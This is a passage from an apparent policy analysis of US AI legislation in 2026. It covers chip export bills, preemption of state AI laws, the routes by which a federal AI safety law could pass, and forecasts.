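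Chip export limits have advanced furthest, and they would bind chip sellers more than AI developers. The three measures are the AI Overwatch Act, the Match Act and the Chip Security Act (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell processors for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where advanced chips are, through inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips themselves.

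### What each side wants on preemption

In March 2026, the White House said it wanted Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to keep states from regulating how companies develop AI, according to Biometric Update. States could still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers, decide where data centres go, and set rules for their own use of AI. Marsha Blackburn's 2025 deal with Cruz collapsed over child safety because of similar wording. The July FRONTIER Act avoided that problem by fully exempting laws that protect minors.

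AI companies disagree about state and federal rules. Anthropic has backed strong state laws, OpenAI would prefer a common baseline, and Leading the Future's donors want federal rules to override state ones. Some companies might reject even a bargain that included preemption, since the trade group NetChoice objected to the audits in the sponsors' earlier draft, the Great American AI Act.

State officials have the most authority to lose. Many attorneys general and governors fought the much broader ban of 2025, but it is unclear how many would fight one limited to frontier models. In return for the lost authority, the July FRONTIER Act would let attorneys general who opted in receive companies' incident reports and sue to enforce the federal penalties.

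Safety groups are divided over whether to accept any preemption. The Alliance for Secure AI opposed the preemption in the earlier draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation would accept narrow preemption under certain conditions, and wants the government to check companies' safety until a private auditing market exists. The group also complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. LawAI, a legal research group, urged Congress to reject the earlier draft but said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

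These positions overlap more than the public argument suggests. The White House, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors and some safety groups accept that states should keep their child-protection laws, and they disagree mainly about rules for developing frontier models. It is less clear what Republicans would gain from a bill like the November revision, which would add federal rules without removing stronger state ones.

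### Where each route would be decided

| Route | Deciding step | Republicans needed in Congress | Channel that matters most there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone bill | Ending debate in the Senate, then the President | 4 senators, or 11 senators and 30 representatives after a veto | Public attention, especially in a few Republican states |
| Must-pass bill | Private talks among leaders and committee chairs | Enough to pass the whole package | Lobbying |
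| Bargain over preemption | Negotiations over the wording | 4 senators, plus one for each Democratic senator lost | Lobbying, including company endorsements |
| More state laws | The governor's signature | None | Lobbying, with constituent contact mattering more in the legislature |
| Action after an incident | Leaders' decision to hold a quick vote | Same as a stand-alone bill | Public attention |

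To pass a stand-alone bill, supporters would have to persuade particular Republican senators. The evidence from Michigan and New Hampshire suggests that calls to legislators work best on bills that get little press, and an AI safety bill in 2027 would get a lot. The threat of super PAC spending would probably matter most in Republican primaries. Even with the votes to end debate, supporters would depend on Trump, and company executives and Republican allies can reach him more easily than voters can.

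A federal AI safety law could be attached to a must-pass bill, as chip measures have been. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's defence bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its own version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). The final text therefore depended on negotiators.

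Nvidia and its rival AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Their trade association had called chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so Foster is the only source for the claim.

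*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them and that Scott's was the last approval needed. At this stage, one committee chair's consent mattered more than any roll-call vote. Congress had not yet voted on the package, and the President could still object.

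Safety duties for AI developers might be harder to add to a defence bill than chip limits aimed at China, which many Republicans already supported. Democratic chairs will take over the committees in January, which will make it easier for supporters to get the text into a package. Trump may also be more likely to sign it, because he would have to reject the whole defence bill to stop one clause. Congress overrode his veto of the defence bill in 2020, which suggests it would do so again, although members may prefer to drop a disputed clause before it leads to a veto.

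A bill that preempted some state AI laws could lose 16 Democratic senators and still reach 60 votes if preemption attracted 20 Republicans. But Democratic leaders would have to schedule a bill that more than a quarter of their senators opposed. House Democrats' hostility to the Great American AI Act suggests that the Speaker would face similar resistance. Because a few words could decide which state laws survive, lobbyists and lawyers who understand the text would probably have the most influence. An endorsement from a large developer could also reassure hesitant Republicans.

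Passing more state laws avoids Congress and the President's veto. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that states have been passing laws on children's use of chatbots, AI at work and catastrophic risks, and that legislators turned to narrower bills after governors vetoed or derailed broader ones. Companies that oppose a bill may need to persuade only the governor, as in California and New York. Constituents' calls may help more while a bill is still in the legislature, because the experiments that found large effects took place in state legislatures.

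The new Congress also makes it harder to override state AI laws. Even if all 44 Republican senators voted for a bill that did only that, it would need 16 Democrats to end debate, and no Democrat supported the 2025 ban. The administration can still use its 2025 executive order against states.

**Action after an incident.** Two cases from 2026 suggest that an incident helps most when a bill is already moving. Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed its July incident, but in December Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) still listed AI kill switches among the subjects of bills waiting in committee. The chip measures had been in the defence bill for months when allegations of spying involving Nvidia surfaced. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported on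 10 November that the allegations made tighter limits more likely, and Scott gave his approval about three weeks later. Scott may have had other reasons, and limits on chip exports already had more Republican support than AI safety rules.

If a new incident occurred in 2027, Democrats would control the agenda, so there could be a vote within weeks. Supporters would still need the same four Republican senators, and in Kahn's study, earlier disasters led to votes but did not increase support for regulation.

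### Forecasts

No published forecast appears to give both a date and a probability for a federal AI safety law, though commentators have made looser predictions. In September, McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI but that the process might be slow. After the election, Smith (2026) argued in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the midterms could bring a federal standard but would not end the differences between state laws.

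Past bills are only a rough guide to an AI safety bill's chances. In Volden and Wiseman's study, 28 per cent of House-passed bills became law on their own, but many of those were minor and unopposed. Congress has overridden only about 7 per cent of ordinary vetoes in its history. A safety bill that Trump opposed would probably do worse than 28 per cent, while one he agreed to in exchange for preemption could do better.
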